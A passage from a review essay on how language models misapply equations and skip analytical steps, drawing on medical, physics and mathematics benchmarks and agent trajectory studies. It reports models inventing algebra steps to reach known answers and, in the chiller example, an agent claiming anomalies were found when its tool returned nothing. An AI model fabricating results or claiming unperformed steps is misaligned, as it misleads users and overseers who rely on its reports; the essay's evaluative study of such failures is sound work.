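Either mistake alone would also have passed. The wrong coefficient gives 133.8, which is 2.5% too low, and the missing subtraction gives 139.6, which is 1.7% too high. The two errors partly cancel when combined. The 5% tolerance applies to the whole sodium level, so it allows an error of 6.9 in a correction of only 10.2.

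Wang and colleagues checked their judge against experts on 46 answers. The judge agreed with the experts 90% of the time on whether the formula was right, compared with 85% agreement between experts. On the values taken from the notes, the judge agreed with the experts 78% of the time, compared with 85% between experts.

The error labels suggest that small models at the time struggled mainly with formulas. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the 940 questions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the judge found 757 formula errors and 426 arithmetic errors, and an answer could have both.

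### Errors in the reference answers

Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty questions, leaving 940. In 45 cases with negative answers, the upper and lower limits of the accepted range were swapped, so no answer could pass. One calculator gave its reference values in milliseconds when the question asked for seconds.

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the code for all 55 calculators and found over 20 errors. One was a misspelled variable name that gave patients with liver disease no points for the condition. A model that applied the scoring system correctly to such a patient would have been marked wrong.

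Krohn-Grimberghe also tested how much of the difficulty came from remembering the formulas. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, answered 51.9% of the 1,100 questions correctly without help and 81.5% with the calculator's specification in the prompt. The unaided score may be somewhat too high, since the model could run Python code and may have used it for arithmetic. Either way, a low score on the original test could mean that a model failed to recall a formula, and doctors don't memorise most of these formulas either.

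With further guidance, 198 answers were still wrong. GPT-5.2, with access to search and tools, got 140 of those right. Krohn-Grimberghe examined the remaining 58, attributed 29 to the model and 19 to the reference answers or the scoring, and found 10 too ambiguous to settle. As models improve, faulty references make up a growing share of the apparent errors.

A newer study, *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), uses a corrected version of the test. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each calculator, and a small model read the patients' notes. The programs were right in 94.9% of cases when given the correct inputs, and the small model read 97.5% of the required values correctly. Final accuracy was only 86.7%, because a single wrong value can make the final answer wrong. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 came from misread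 notes and 66 from the programs or from details such as rounding and output format.

In one of those 66 cases, the program had to convert a dose of hydrocortisone into dexamethasone, another steroid. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" first, found those letters inside "hydrocortisone", and applied the conversion factor for cortisone. It returned 4.89 mg, with no error message, instead of the reference value of 6.029 mg.

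Even this reference value, 6.029 mg, looks slightly off. By the usual equivalence of 20 mg of hydrocortisone to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, the dose should be 6.11 mg. Shortening the factor 0.0375 to 0.037 before multiplying gives 6.029, and Krohn-Grimberghe had listed premature rounding among this calculator's faults. The discrepancy is 1.3%, the same size as the error in the sodium case, so a tolerance tight enough to reject the wrong sodium formula would also have rejected the right steroid dose.

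### Choosing the equation

Another weakness of MedCalc-Bench as a measure of misapplied equations is that its questions usually name the calculator, so the model doesn't have to choose one. The sodium question, for example, named Hillier's equation. The column problem would be much easier if it specified Johnson's formula for the failure load.

*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,268 cases, many of which describe only the clinical goal, such as assessing a patient's risk of stroke and bleeding. Some cases need several calculators, and in 62 of these, one calculator depends on the result of another. Zhao and colleagues score the choice of calculator, the extracted values and the final result separately. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) also has separate measures for choosing the calculator and getting the number right.

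Wang and colleagues built a system that looks up the formula before calculating. It did well when the question named the calculator, but Zhao and colleagues found that it retrieved no valid calculators for the 62 dependent cases, where the question didn't name one.

### Current models and tighter tolerances

The best recent evidence on leading models comes from medical physics, where specialists calculate radiation doses and the shielding of treatment rooms. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) uses code that follows the field's professional protocols to generate problems and compute the reference answers. A program grades the final number without an LLM judge. Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Nusrat converts the answer to the reference unit before comparing, and an answer in an incompatible unit fails.

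Four models scored at least 99% without tools. GPT-6 Astra got all of its 300 problems right, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 99.3% and 99.7% on 600 problems. These problems supply nearly all the data and follow established protocols, so solving them is probably easier than choosing a method in an unfamiliar situation. Still, the scores are far higher than older results on heat shields or medical calculators would suggest.

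The grader marked only nine answers from these four models as wrong, and four of the nine were arguably right. Nusrat had checked the reference code against a second program, and the two agreed almost perfectly on 60,000 problems. But both programs followed the same written specification, which differed from the official report on radiation shielding on one point and left another unspecified. The four disputed answers followed the report. Programs that share a specification also share its mistakes, so even when they agree, the original source still needs to be checked.

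Nusrat also chose the tolerances more systematically than most. The procedure changes the inputs at random by up to 0.05%, measures how much the answer moves, and adds an allowance for rounding. The tolerance is the smallest of a few standard values that covers this total. It was 1% for most types of problem and 0.5% for calibrating a treatment beam.

To find out what such a grader would miss, Nusrat listed 97 mistakes that a physicist could make, such as leaving out a correction, and computed the wrong answers they would produce. Counting each mistake separately at each difficulty level gave 180 combinations. When a mistake typically changed the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the grader rejected the wrong answer in 71% to 100% of trials. In 26 combinations, the typical change was smaller than the tolerance, and the grader rejected the wrong answer in at most 48% of trials.

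Two opposite errors can also cancel out, leaving the result within the tolerance. Nusrat found an example in the beam calibration answers of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model.

The grader failed to detect some omissions. In the most complete beam-calibration problems, the protocol requires a correction for the electrometer, the instrument that measures the charge from the radiation detector. Omitting this correction never caused the grader to reject an answer, because the dose stayed within 0.5% of the reference every time.

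## Misapplied equations

A language model can arrive at the wrong equation by applying a theory outside the range where it holds, taking an equation from the wrong field because of a familiar word, keeping a symbol's usual meaning when the question defines it differently, or working backwards from an answer it already has. Researchers have published at least one clear case of each. The cause is harder to establish, because the model may never have learned the right equation, or may know it and fail to use it.

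### A theory outside its range

One of the heat-shield problems from Zheng and colleagues asks for a proof instead of a number. It concerns the pressure coefficient, which is the rise in pressure at a vehicle's surface, scaled by the density and speed of the oncoming air. At very high speeds this coefficient stops depending on the Mach number M, the vehicle's speed divided by the speed of sound. The standard proof starts from the equations for a slanted shock wave and lets M grow without limit. For a surface at an angle θ to the flow, a simple approximation to the result is:

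Cp = 2 sin²θ

GPT-5.2 instead used a theory for moderate supersonic speeds, which treats the vehicle as a small disturbance to the air. Zheng and colleagues put the theory's limit at about Mach 3. GPT-5.2 stretched the coordinates that run across the flow by a factor of √(M² − 1), which removed M from the governing equation, and concluded that the pressure coefficient doesn't depend on M. The algebra and the conclusion were right, but the LLM judge gave the answer zero for formula selection and 20 out of 100 overall.

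The proof would have collapsed if GPT-5.2 had gone on to calculate the pressure. M had only moved from the equation into the stretched coordinates, and it comes back in the theory's textbook result:

Cp = 2θ/√(M² − 1)

Here θ is in radians. For a surface at 10°, the equation gives a coefficient of about 0.035 at Mach 10 and 0.017 at Mach 20. The coefficient halves when it should barely change, so the chosen theory contradicts the principle that GPT-5.2 was trying to prove.

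The judge's marks for this problem may also be unreliable. GLM-5 scored 100 with the right framework, but the excerpt that Zheng and colleagues print from its answer contains an error. GLM-5 wrote the coefficient as f/M², with f approaching 2 sin²θ, which would make the coefficient fall to zero. The proof works only if f grows in proportion to M².

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, from early 2025, describes a second case. The task was to approximate an integral from b to 1 by a cubic polynomial in b, with at least 90% accuracy for every b between 0 and 1. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini split this into the integral from 0 to 1 minus the integral from 0 to b. For the second part they used a Taylor series, a polynomial that matches a function near one point, and built it around zero, assuming b was small. Then they put b = 1 into the same polynomial to get the first part. For this function,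 the series around zero doesn't converge at any distance from zero, so using it was doubtful even for small b. The physicists who wrote the problem built their series around 1 instead. In their view, the model's reasoning seemed to reflect that the approximation held only for small b, so the error resembles printing the slenderness limit of a column and then using Euler's formula anyway.

### Familiar words

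Some heat shields release gas through their surface into the air flowing past. Another problem from Zheng and colleagues asks for the condition that holds at such a wall:

ρw·vw = ṁw

Here ρw is the density of the gas at the wall, vw is its speed away from the wall, and ṁw is the mass released per second from each unit of area. The derivation needs only conservation of mass. All the mass that enters a thin box around the surface from the wall has to leave into the air. GPT-5.2 used this argument and got full marks.

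Claude Opus 4.5 took "injection" to mean a fuel injector and used the equation for flow through a small opening, ṁ = Cd·A·√(2ρΔP). GLM-5 took "porous wall" and "mass injection" as signs of a soil problem and used Darcy's law, which describes groundwater flow. The judge scored their answers 20 and 0, respectively.

Zheng and colleagues classify both answers as hallucinations, though the equations are real but misapplied. Darcy's law is related to the subject, since engineers also use it for gas seeping through a porous heat shield. But it doesn't answer the question, and GLM-5 went on to discuss a "soil foundation".

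Formula selection accounted for about 18% of the errors, hallucinations for about 14%, and "domain mismatch" for about 9%. If some of the answers in the last two groups also used real equations from the wrong field, the share of misapplied equations is above 18% and could be as high as 41%.

Zheng and colleagues infer the role of the words from the overlap in vocabulary, but one answer from each model can't confirm that inference. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Semantic Deception* (2025). They replaced the digits and signs in a simple addition with other symbols and gave the model the key. In one prompt, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =, so the correct answer was 40,896. Every condition used the same five sums, with ten attempts at each.

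GPT-4o got 94% of the sums right when the symbols were meaningless strings of letters. Its accuracy fell to 90% when the symbols were random words, 82% when the words formed an ordinary sentence, 60% when they formed a request for a longer piece of text, and 40% when they formed a question with a one-word answer. It always attempted the sum and never answered the question instead, but the words still disrupted the calculation. OpenAI's o1 got every sum right except in the last condition, where it scored 94% and answered the question instead of the sum in the remaining cases.

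So familiar words can interfere with a task even when the model has recognised the task. The effect was large in GPT-4o and small in o1, which is a reason to doubt that it would be large in current models. The published figures may also contain a copying error, since DeepSeek's r1 has exactly the same scores as GPT-4o in four of the five conditions. None of these prompts required the model to choose between equations, so the results support the explanation for the "porous wall" answer only indirectly.

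### Usual meanings and conventions

In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) use the term "semantic override" for answers that keep the usual meaning of a symbol after the prompt has redefined it. They wrote 30 short prompts about digital logic and gave each to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, without tools. Some prompts redefined an operator or a circuit component. Others left out necessary information, contradicted themselves, used ambiguous hardware terms or invited the model to answer a different question. When a prompt had no single answer, the model had to point that out to be marked correct.

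In ordinary digital logic, AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One prompt redefined AB as A + B and asked the model to simplify AB + A′B. Under the new definition this becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or A′ is true. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered B, which is correct under the usual meaning of AB. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the new definition. Another prompt described a NAND gate as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected that description and used the standard gate.

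On the seven prompts with redefinitions, Claude and ChatGPT each answered six correctly (85.7%) and Gemini answered five (71.4%), for a total of four wrong answers. Thota and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that redefinitions were the hardest type of prompt for all three models. ChatGPT did slightly worse on ambiguous hardware terms, and Claude and Gemini did just as badly when information was missing as they did on redefinitions. The study shows that the error occurs in strong models, but seven prompts are too few to estimate how often.

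The NAND answer is also debatable. A standard NAND gate does the opposite of what the prompt described, and the user may have made a mistake. A model that always follows the prompt will misapply an equation whenever the user does. In the workflow from Jeon and colleagues, the user asked for Euler's formula and the agents complied without checking whether it applied.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes the same tendency beyond logic gates, in mathematics and puzzles, where reasoning models kept to familiar lines of argument when a user's instructions were unusual.

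In physics, the redefinition is often just a different convention. One problem in *TPBench* was to find the magnetic moment of a particle that interacts with a heavier one, with the interaction strength defined using an extra factor of 1/√2. The model reproduced the published result without accounting for this factor. Since the effect depends on the square of the interaction strength, this would double the heavier particle's contribution. In another problem, all the advanced models left out a minus sign, probably because the problem's sign convention differed from that of most of the literature.

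Krohn-Grimberghe found that models sometimes used a different version of a medical formula from the one MedCalc-Bench required, such as the 2009 equation for kidney function instead of the 2021 one. If a question doesn't specify the version, this may be a fault in the question.

### Working back from a known answer

The TPBench paper, published in February 2025, gives examples of models that made up algebra rules to reach a result they already had. In one, GPT-4o falsely steps from √(ωσ) to √(ωσ)·(1/√2 + i/√2). The right-hand side is the textbook answer for a wave entering a good conductor, since k = √(iωσ) in suitable units and √i = 1/√2 + i/√2. GPT-4o had apparently lost the factor i earlier, and the invented step put it back. Another line from GPT-4o in the same paper drops an i from a wave equation in this way.

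The rule that o1 made up to stop its expression from becoming zero had the same purpose. Even so, o1 reached the correct solution in only one of several attempts.

In a third example, the integral from b to 1 has a value of about 1.652 at b = 0. On some attempts o3-mini confidently gave this value as π/2, or about 1.571, and it could not produce a coherent proof even after repeated requests. The made-up value is 4.9% too low, so it would pass a 5% tolerance. It is also closer to the correct value than the physicists' cubic approximation, which gives 1.546.

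When a derivation became too long, the models of that time often skipped it. They wrote something like "after a lengthy (but straightforward) calculation" and then gave a result probably recalled from the literature. This could work well when the literature and the problem used the same conventions, but the missing minus sign arose because the conventions differed.

These examples are nearly two years old, and the best models at the time solved fewer than a fifth of TPBench's research-level problems. An invented rule also isn't strictly a misapplied equation, because it was never valid anywhere.

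### Missing knowledge

The simplest explanation for a wrong equation is that the model never learned the right one. Zheng and colleagues found large differences between topics, which support this explanation. GPT-5.2 averaged 93.1 on Newtonian theory, which treats air as particles striking a surface and gives the 2 sin²θ formula. It averaged 12.0 on viscous interaction, in which the slow layer of air next to the surface grows thick enough to change the flow outside it. Textbooks and lecture notes cover Newtonian theory widely, while viscous interaction appears mostly in specialist references.

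Zheng and colleagues didn't count how often each topic appears in training data, and viscous interaction has only 30 problems. The specialist topics may also be harder. The amount of published material doesn't explain all of the differences either, since GLM-5 averaged 10.0 on nonequilibrium flow, in which the gas moves too fast for its chemistry to settle, while GPT-5.2 scored at least 50 on the same problems.

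Further training provides a second piece of evidence. Zheng and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on extra problems, many of which appeared to need one formula but required another. Its score rose from 18.3 to 46.5 on viscous interaction and from 24.7 to 46.4 on nonequilibrium flow, but only from 78.2 to 81.4 on Newtonian theory. Lower scores leave more room to improve, but the training also recovered a larger share of the missing points on the first two topics, about 35% on viscous interaction and 29% on nonequilibrium flow, compared with about 15% on Newtonian theory.

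They interpret this as filling a gap in knowledge. But to prevent leaks, they kept all the problems from each textbook chapter on the same side of the train-test split, so the training problems may have contained few of the formulas the test needed. In that case, the model probably got better at choosing among formulas it already knew.

In a more direct test, Zheng and colleagues gave the models a one-page sheet with the 20 formulas that the problems used most. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for formula selection rose by 0.12 points out of 2, and GPT-5.2's rose by 0.05. Each gain was only about a third of the marks that the model had been losing. Some of the remaining errors may have needed formulas that weren't on the sheet, but in others the model probably had the right formula on the sheet and used a different one.

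For medical calculators, missing knowledge was a large part of the problem. When Krohn-Grimberghe put the calculator's specification in the prompt, errors in recalling formulas nearly disappeared, and most of the remaining mistakes were misread values and imprecise arithmetic. But those questions usually name the calculator, so the result provides little evidence about how models choose between equations.

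### Knowledge that goes unused

The other explanation is that the model knows the right method, or the limits of the wrong one, but doesn't apply that knowledge. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATH-Perturb* with 279 difficult problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Mathematically trained doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each problem: a simple one that the original method still solves, and a hard one in which a small change in wording makes that method fail.

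In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The probability that they are in three consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the problem is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three still have to be in consecutive seats, but the second presenter also has to be in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the seats had to be consecutive, but then gave the original answer of 1/12. Over 20 attempts it got the problem right half the time, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

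All 18 models did worse on the hard versions:

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The simple versions act as a control. o1-mini's score didn't fall on them, so new numbers alone didn't cause its 16.5-point drop on the hard versions. But the hard versions also need more advanced mathematics, so the drop doesn't measure misapplied methods alone. To estimate how often models misapplied methods, Huang and colleagues examined problems that a model had solved in an easier version but failed in the hard one. From 20 such errors, they estimated that carrying over the old problem's assumptions, method or question caused about 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The sample is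 small, but the higher share in the stronger model fits their explanation that better models make fewer ordinary mistakes, so this kind makes up more of the total.

The researchers also gave each model the original problem and its solution as a worked example. Among the large closed models, this corrected 24–40% of the earlier errors on the hard versions. It also caused new errors on problems the models had previously solved, equal in number to 18–40% of the earlier errors. For most models the net gain was less than five points. Showing a model a worked example of a slender column could therefore make it more likely to use Euler's formula on a stocky one.

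Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tested more directly whether a model has the knowledge it fails to use. They gave 2,500 mathematics problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. When the final answer was wrong, a much larger model identified the sentence where the solution first went wrong. If that sentence contradicted the problem or an earlier step, the researchers called it a context conflict. If it was simply false, the larger model rewrote it as a standalone question for the small model to answer.

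The small model solved 66.3% of the problems. In 22.8% it made an error in the solution but answered the separate question correctly, in 3.8% it got both wrong, and in 7.1% there was a context conflict. Excluding context conflicts, the model had the relevant knowledge in about six of every seven errors. A different judge model gave similar figures, with 21.0% for errors where the separate answer was correct and 4.4% for those where both were wrong.

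This is good evidence that missing knowledge isn't the main cause of errors on these problems. It is weaker evidence about equations, because the "facts" in the study include arithmetic such as 7 × 8 as well as theorems and formulas, and the results don't separate them. A model that makes occasional random slips would also tend to answer correctly when asked again, even if the surrounding text didn't contribute to the slip.

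The result also depends on the wording of the larger model's separate question. If the question were about the load given by Euler's formula for the 1.0 m column, the small model would correctly answer 606 kN, and its original error would count as a failure to use knowledge it had. If the question were about the failure load, the small model might repeat the mistake, and the same error would count as missing knowledge.

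A second experiment by Hu and colleagues partly answers the objection about random slips. They added irrelevant statements from the same area of mathematics to problems from three standard sets. The small model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 7 to 8 points on the other two. Random slips alone would not produce such a difference. However, a language model wrote the added statements. It was instructed not to change the answers, but some statements may have done so, which could explain part of the drop.

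### Training for consistent steps

Hu and colleagues then used these findings to design a training method. If a model usually knows the relevant fact, its mistakes should tend to differ between attempts while its correct steps agree. Their method builds on an existing one, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes several solutions to each problem, here eight, and learns from how they compare. Each solution i gets a reward R, mainly for a correct answer, and an "advantage":

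Ai = (Ri − average R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In ordinary GRPO, every step in a solution has the same advantage, so a false step in a successful solution gets as much credit as the sound ones.

The new method adjusts the credit for each step. The model compares the step with each of the other seven solutions and gives +1 if that solution supports it, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The sum of these marks is the step's consistency score, with a weight of 0.8 for solutions that earned a positive reward and 0.2 for the rest. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a step's score exceeds the average for its own solution, the advantage of that step is multiplied by:

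w = 1 + sign(Ai) × 0.05 × z

The multiplier is always between 0.8 and 1.2. A step with z = 1 gets 5% more credit in a successful solution and 5% less blame in an unsuccessful one.

After training with the new method, the share of problems with an error on a known fact fell from 22.8% to 16.9%, and the share solved rose from 66.3% to 72.2%. But these gains are relative to the untrained model, and ordinary GRPO also helps a lot. On MATH-500, the small model scored 78.0% before training, 84.8% after GRPO and 85.4% after the new method. Across seven tests of mathematics and factual accuracy, the new method beat GRPO by about 2 to 3.5 points, depending on the model, and took about 40% more training time.

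The method needs at least one attempt that uses the right equation, so it would not help much with an equation that a model misapplies every time. If all eight solutions used Euler's formula for the stocky column, each step would agree with the others. All eight would also get the same reward, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

### Arithmetic

To test whether many apparent errors of method are really arithmetic mistakes, Zheng and colleagues had two models write out their numerical expressions and used a Python program to evaluate them. The average method score rose by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the formula-selection score didn't change.

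The small gain is less informative than it looks. Arithmetic has a weight of only 15% in that score, and GPT-5.2 was already averaging 1.84 out of 2 on it, so perfect arithmetic could have added only about 1.2 points directly. The share of numerical answers within 1% of the reference is a better guide:

| Model | No help | With calculator | With formula sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.4% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
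| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3% | 38.1% | 40.5% |

By this measure, the calculator corrected about 10% of GPT-5.2's inexact answers and 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. That still supports the conclusion that arithmetic was a minor cause. But the calculator helped GPT-5.2 more than the formula sheet did, which suggests that the model wasn't missing the most common formulas.

All six percentages are also multiples of 1/42, so the test probably used only 42 problems. If it did, the calculator improved two answers for each model. The unchanged formula-selection score is the more reliable part of the result, because we have no reason to expect a calculator to change which equation a model chooses.

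Mistakes in method can also be counted as mistakes in arithmetic. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a test of models that read both text and images, found that the two kinds of mistake tend to occur together, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.75 depending on the subject. The paper's explanation is that a wrong equation leads to wrong numbers later, which the judge marks as arithmetic errors. A correlation can't establish this, since weak answers may contain more errors of every kind. In the same test, misuse of stress formulas was a leading problem in mechanics of materials, with 44 cases, and wrong formulas accounted for 31 errors in fluid mechanics.

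Arithmetic matters more when the question already determines the method. On MedCalc-Bench, Krohn-Grimberghe found that a mid-range model often got powers and logarithms of decimals slightly wrong, but by enough to miss the 5% tolerance. Algebra was also a major weakness of the early-2025 models in TPBench. These models often dropped minus signs and constants between lines.

### Where both explanations hold

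Some errors seem to come from missing knowledge, and others from knowledge the model had but didn't use. GPT-5.2's score of 12.0 on viscous interaction is most easily explained by missing knowledge. Its failed proof about the Mach number is harder to explain that way, because it scored above 90 on Newtonian theory and shock waves, the two topics the proof draws on. The "porous wall" problem needed only conservation of mass, which GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 certainly know.

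Missing knowledge and habit can also contribute to the same error. A model that has never learned a specialist formula still tends to produce an answer, and out of habit it is likely to use a common formula from a neighbouring topic. This would fit Yang and Wang's finding that most wrong answers from mid-range models were recognisable textbook shortcuts.

The mix of errors seems to change as models improve. The clearest recent evidence is *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (October 2026), a test on quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. Weaker models mostly applied the wrong physics. Stronger ones seldom did, but they sometimes made calculation errors, answered a different question from the one asked, or substituted a familiar textbook result for the one the problem required. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 85.3% on this test and the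 newer Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7%, so the best models now make few errors of any type on well-defined problems of this kind.

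## Omitted analytical steps

A model can choose suitable equations throughout and still get a technical problem wrong by omitting a required step. An agent can also report that it completed a step it never performed. This omission is visible only in the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

### What can be missing

| What is missing | Example | What a reader needs in order to notice |
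|---|---|---|
| An applicability check | The slenderness of a column before using Euler's formula | The limits of the formula |
| A term in an equation | The release of tritium as heat repairs the defects that trap it | The full equation, or the physics behind it |
| A sub-analysis | One of the two cases in which a product equals zero | A list of the cases |
| A verification | Comparing the column's stress with the yield stress | The habit of testing a result |
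| A step reported as done | A test of sensor data that returned nothing | The trajectory |

One step can sometimes make up for the omission of another. In the 1.0 m column problem, comparing the stress from Euler's formula with the yield stress would have exposed the error even without the slenderness check. At 1.4 m, that comparison would not have helped, because the calculated stress is well below the yield stress even though the column is still outside the formula's valid range.

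Proofs can also omit the check that a result's conditions hold. *ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of agents that writes research papers in applied mathematics, gives an example from statistics. Suppose that n noisy measurements of the same quantity each have a variance of at most σ². If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the variance of the average is at most σ²/n. If they are not, the safe bound is σ². He and colleagues found that models sometimes use the bound for independent errors without checking for independence, which with 100 measurements could make the variance look 100 times smaller than it is. Models also sometimes overlook independence that does hold, which gives a bound that is true but weaker than necessary.

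### Why a gap is hard to see

A reader can check a false statement by looking it up, but can notice a missing step only by knowing which steps the procedure requires and comparing the answer with them.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its definitions. The paper studies agents that manage simulated industrial equipment, such as chillers, which supply cold water to cool buildings. One agent fetches sensor data, one identifies likely failures, one analyses how readings change over time, and one writes work orders. Each step consists of a thought (the agent's reasoning), an action (usually a tool call) and an observation (what the tool returns).

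Let g be the thought or action at a given step, E the observations so far, K the task specification and R the agent's role. Writing ⊭ for "is not consistent with", Badave and colleagues count g as a hallucination if:

g ⊭ E, or g ⊭ K, or g ⊭ R

They then define five types, which need different amounts of context to detect:

- A factual hallucination contradicts the true data. A reader who has the data can find it from one step alone.
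- A referential hallucination refers to something that never appeared earlier. Finding it takes the previous steps.
- A logical hallucination draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, even if the premises are correct.
- A procedural hallucination skips, reorders or fabricates a step that the task requires, or claims to have completed a step that is absent from the trajectory. Badave and colleagues describe it as "invisible without knowledge of the prescribed workflow".
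- A scope hallucination occurs when an agent acts outside its role, even if what it says is correct.

The procedural type covers most omitted steps, though it also includes steps done in the wrong order. (Li and colleagues' survey uses the same name for something else, a true answer reached without sound reasoning or evidence.)

The formula is weak at detecting omissions because it tests what the agent wrote, and a skipped step leaves nothing to test. It can detect an omission only through its effects, when the agent takes a later action too soon or claims too much in its final answer.

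The prescribed workflow also has only one fixed rule, which is that the time-series agent needs data from the sensor agent. The agents can otherwise work in various orders, and a reviewer has to infer any other required steps from the task.

### How often agents skip steps

Badave and colleagues' dataset, called Trajel, contains 225 trajectories from six models working on 42 industrial tasks. Human reviewers labelled each one and marked where the problem began. They found at least one hallucination in 153 of the 224 trajectories with a complete label, or 68.3%. The types were distributed as follows:

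| Type | Trajectories | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 95 | 38.5% |
| Factual | 65 | 26.3% |
| Scope | 49 | 19.8% |
| Logical | 21 | 8.5% |
| Referential | 17 | 6.9% |

The shares are out of 247 labels, because a trajectory can have several. Of all 225 trajectories, 42% had a procedural hallucination. Nearly half of the affected trajectories (48.7%) had more than one type of hallucination. Procedural hallucinations most often occurred together with factual ones (27 trajectories) or scope ones (26).

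Results for individual models suggest that procedural failures are unusually persistent. The share of trajectories with any hallucination ranged from 52% for the best model to 81% for the worst, but the share with a procedural one ranged only from 38% to 48%. The best model had far fewer factual and scope errors than the worst, but almost as many procedural ones (17 versus 18, in 42 trajectories each). Badave and colleagues identify the models only by number, so it is unclear whether newer or larger models would do better.

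In one example, an agent confidently reported a finding even though a step of the analysis was missing. The agents were asked to look for anomalies in the flow of water through a chiller's condenser during one week in April 2020. They downloaded the sensor history and confirmed that the file contained the right readings. They then ran the anomaly-detection tool, which returned a blank result with no error message. The agent that wrote the summary reported, "Yes, anomalies were detected".

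Badave and colleagues label this both procedural and factual, since the agent cited a test that produced no result and made one up. The procedural fault would remain even if the chiller did have anomalies that week, and the answer would be right only by luck, like the 151 kN for the 2.0 m column. The agents checked that the input file contained the readings but never checked that the tool had returned a result.

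The prevalence figures have several weaknesses. Badave and colleagues call the human review blind, but the files they gave reviewers included an LLM judge's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first. Reviewers spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each trajectory, and the judge often disagreed with them. The guidelines told reviewers not to count a failure as a hallucination without clear evidence of fabrication. A reviewer who followed that rule strictly would not have counted a step the agent forgot, so the 95 may leave out some omissions. It may also include trajectories in which the agent only changed the order of the steps. The figures are good evidence that procedural failures were common in this simulated setting, but they don't give a rate for omitted steps alone.

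### A term missing from the source

The agent that left a term out of a tritium model, in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and was writing code for TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium moves through materials. The correct equation for the trapped tritium is:

∂C_T/∂t = α_t·C_e·C/N − α_r·C_T − k·C_T

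Here C_T is the concentration of trapped tritium, C is the concentration of mobile tritium, C_e is the concentration of empty traps, and N is the density of sites in the crystal. The first term on the right adds tritium as mobile atoms enter traps, at a rate set by α_t. The second removes atoms that escape from traps, at a rate α_r. The agent left out the third term, which removes atoms whose traps disappear as heat repairs the defects, at a rate k.

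The shortened equation looks complete because it is a real equation, suitable for traps that last. The tritium paper uses it in a second case, for deuterium in tungsten. The error can therefore be described either as omitting a term from the full equation or as using the short equation outside the conditions where it holds.

Comparing the code's output with experimental data might not have exposed the omission either. According to the published values, atoms at 700 K escape their traps about 330 times as fast as the traps disappear. Most of the defects also survive until about 750 K, when the main release of tritium is already over. The missing term would therefore have changed the predicted release curve very little for this sample. It would matter much more in a material whose defects heal faster. The developers found the omission through human review and extensive testing, which showed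 that the model responded wrongly to changes in defect healing.

Later adjusting eight parameters to fit the measured curve cut the error from 23.1% to 9.2%. This kind of fitting can hide a missing term because the parameters shift to compensate for it.

Whether the omission was the agent's error depends partly on the original publication, which the tritium paper describes in two ways. The paper says in one place that the agent reproduced an "omission" in the publication, and in another that the agent mirrored an "ambiguity". The agent copied the publication faithfully if the term was missing there, but chose the wrong reading if the publication was ambiguous.

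The agent's omission is arguably excusable. Its task was to implement an existing model, and an agent that adds terms to published equations without disclosing them would be hard to audit. If the publication is the task specification, the agent skipped no required step, and the omission would not be a procedural hallucination under Badave and colleagues' definition.

But the agent had enough information to notice the problem. The publication includes a separate equation for the disappearance of defects, and the developer had asked the agent which physical mechanisms were likely to matter. If traps disappear, the tritium inside them has to go somewhere. The best response would have been to implement the equation as published and point out the inconsistency. On this view, the agent was wrong not to warn the developer, even if the missing term was the source's error. According to the tritium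 paper, the person directing the work is responsible for the submitted code.

### Skipped computations and missing cases

Omitted steps can be easier to count in proofs, because a proof is supposed to contain every step that matters. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (Yang, Tazwar and colleagues, 2026) collects 34 proof tasks from 11 robotics papers. Each task is to prove how much worse a given algorithm's route for a robot can be than the best possible route.

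The simplest example they give is the problem of visiting every city and returning home. A well-known algorithm guarantees a route that costs at most 1.5 times the minimum, and the proof has three parts:

1. The cheapest network connecting all the cities costs no more than the best route, because removing one leg from that route leaves such a network.
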